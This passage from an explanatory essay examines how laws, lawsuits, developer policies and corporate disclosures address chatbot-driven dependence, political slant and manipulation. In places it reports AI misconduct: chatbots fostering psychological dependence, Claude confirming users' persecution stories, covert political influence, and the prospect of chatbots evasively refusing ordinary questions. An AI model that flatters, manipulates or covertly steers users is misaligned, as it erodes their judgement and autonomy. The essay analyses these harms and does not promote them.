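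An earlier draft of the California bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards, which slot machines use to keep people playing, but legislators removed that part before the bill passed. The final law requires that users be told what the chatbot is and what to do in a crisis, but does little about the design features that could make them dependent on it. A federal bill that Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) describes would similarly require companies to monitor conversations for suicidal thoughts. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, would enforce it, and companies that followed the agency's guidance in good faith would have a defence.

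Lawsuits have gone further than these laws in treating dependence as a harm. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its characters and killed himself. Her claims included deceptive and unfair trade practices under Florida law. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the design was unlawful. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, similarly alleging that the company had designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence.

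Such cases help hold companies responsible for severe harm to identifiable people. They are much less useful to someone who has lost only confidence in her own judgement through dependence on a chatbot, because she would have difficulty proving that loss or showing that the chatbot caused it.

American rules on AI in political campaigns mostly concern impersonation. In February 2024, after New Hampshire voters received calls with a fake recording of President Biden telling them not to vote in a primary, the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that existing limits on automated calls cover AI-generated voices. More than half the states have passed laws on deceptive AI-made images or recordings of candidates. These rules don't cover a chatbot that argues for a candidate without impersonating anyone. A 2018 California law comes closer. It prohibits using an undisclosed bot to influence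 a vote, but only if the person using it intends to mislead people about whether it's a bot.

Courts have limited some of these laws. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election content for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. That law covered fabricated images and recordings, so a law against one-sided but true arguments would probably face even more resistance.

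### What developers promise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published rules against some kinds of influence that the laws don't cover. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, bars them from steering users towards an agenda of their own. It counts selective emphasis and the omission of relevant viewpoints as steering, along with psychological manipulation. It also says models should "assume an objective point of view". The 2025 versions let models write political arguments for a broad audience, but not messages designed to exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group.

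These rules would cover both the slanted autocomplete and the covert remarks about basic income. But someone still has to decide which viewpoints have enough support to deserve a mention. It is also unclear when adapting a message to an audience becomes exploiting that audience. For example, a leaflet for pensioners about heating subsidies addresses a real concern but may also frighten them.

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to protect people's epistemic autonomy, their ability to reason and reach their own conclusions. Claude may influence people with evidence, sound arguments and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them, that is a warning sign of manipulation. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would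 endorse it on reflection.

This test gives a sensible answer for the nurse who lets a chatbot plan her household. But Claude usually can't know what a stranger would endorse on reflection. Good principles also don't guarantee that Claude will behave well. A month before the constitution came out, Anthropic's researchers were finding conversations in which Claude had confirmed users' stories of persecution.

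Google DeepMind has a threshold for dangerous capabilities rather than a rule for each conversation. In September 2025, it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets the capability levels at which a model needs extra safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, making severe, large-scale harm more likely. In November 2025, the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro hadn't reached this threshold. The company has to judge what counts as substantial, severe and high-stakes. A model that made millions of people slightly more favourable to one policy might never reach the threshold.

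OpenAI moved in the other direction in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the risks it tracks in its equivalent framework. It said it would address it through the Model Spec and its terms of use instead. Any of these companies could change its rules again, and a user harmed because a company ignored its own rules might have no legal claim.

### Few large companies mention the risk

Most companies that use AI have no published rules of this kind. For *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest, 4% mentioned loss of human agency and 6% mentioned overreliance, compared with 41% for discrimination. All four that mentioned loss of agency were in the information sector, which includes software, telecommunications and media.

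An estimated 0.4% of the 1,000 largest companies mentioned loss of agency as a risk. The estimate is so low because none of the 100 smaller companies in the sample mentioned it. Even the upper end of the uncertainty range, 3.1%, is only about one company in thirty.

A company may manage a risk without publishing anything about it, or mention a risk and do nothing about it. Saeri and colleagues' sample also left out several leading AI developers because they weren't listed on a stock exchange at the time. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks, though seldom in enough detail to show which risk it addressed.

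Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of AI risks. They point out that when the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% compared with similar European companies. Loss of agency would be harder to report because, unlike emissions, it has no agreed unit. A bank could report how often customers changed an AI-recommended investment, but a low figure might mean that the advice was good or that nobody was checking it.

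### How far the rules should reach

Critics of narrow rules can point to the wedding guests whose shared chatbot changed a norm without deceiving anyone. A law that requires either intent or significant harm to a person wouldn't cover that case, or an editing tool that makes everybody sound a little more certain than they are. If harms like these matter most, bans such as Article 5(1)(a) leave most of the problem unaddressed.

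Broader bans would create other problems. A rule against changing many people's opinions without their noticing would cover accurate answers that favour one side. It might also cover a chatbot that talks people out of conspiracy theories. Developers who feared a fine might make their chatbots refuse to discuss politics, or give a tenant who asks whether her landlord must return her deposit a list of considerations instead of an answer. Government officials would also have to decide what the public would have thought without the chatbot, which is an uncomfortable power to give people whose jobs depend on public opinion.

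The EU's new ban on sexual images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who haven't consented. Legislators acknowledged in the regulation that the ban interferes with freedom of expression, but defended it as "closely tailored" because of these limits. Nobody has found a comparably clear boundary for political slant, since any answer about a subject such as taxes has to put some points first and leave others out.

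Some people therefore argue for concentrating on open persuasion, which is easier to regulate. Regulators can identify a campaign that runs an openly persuasive chatbot and require it to say who is paying, keep copies of its conversations and correct false claims. Hidden influence is harder to detect, and the company responsible may not know about it. Open persuasion was also far more effective than covert remarks in the field experiment, so regulators would be concentrating on the stronger influence.

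People need less protection from persuasion they know about than from hidden persuasion. Open political argument is also the speech that constitutions protect most strongly. Rules for it can reasonably require disclosure and perhaps accuracy, but they can't go much further without restricting ordinary campaigning.

Requiring developers to look for hidden and unintended influence seems more promising than a wider ban. Regulators could require the developers of the most widely used chatbots to test for political slant and sycophancy, give independent researchers access and publish the results. The EU's rules for the most advanced models already go some way towards this. Officials would not have to decide which opinions are correct, and users would not have to prove harm. Such a duty would do little for the wedding guests, because a test for slant would not flag a reasonable answer that everyone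 receives. It would be more useful against a chatbot that favours one party, because voters, journalists and rival developers could see the slant and respond to it.
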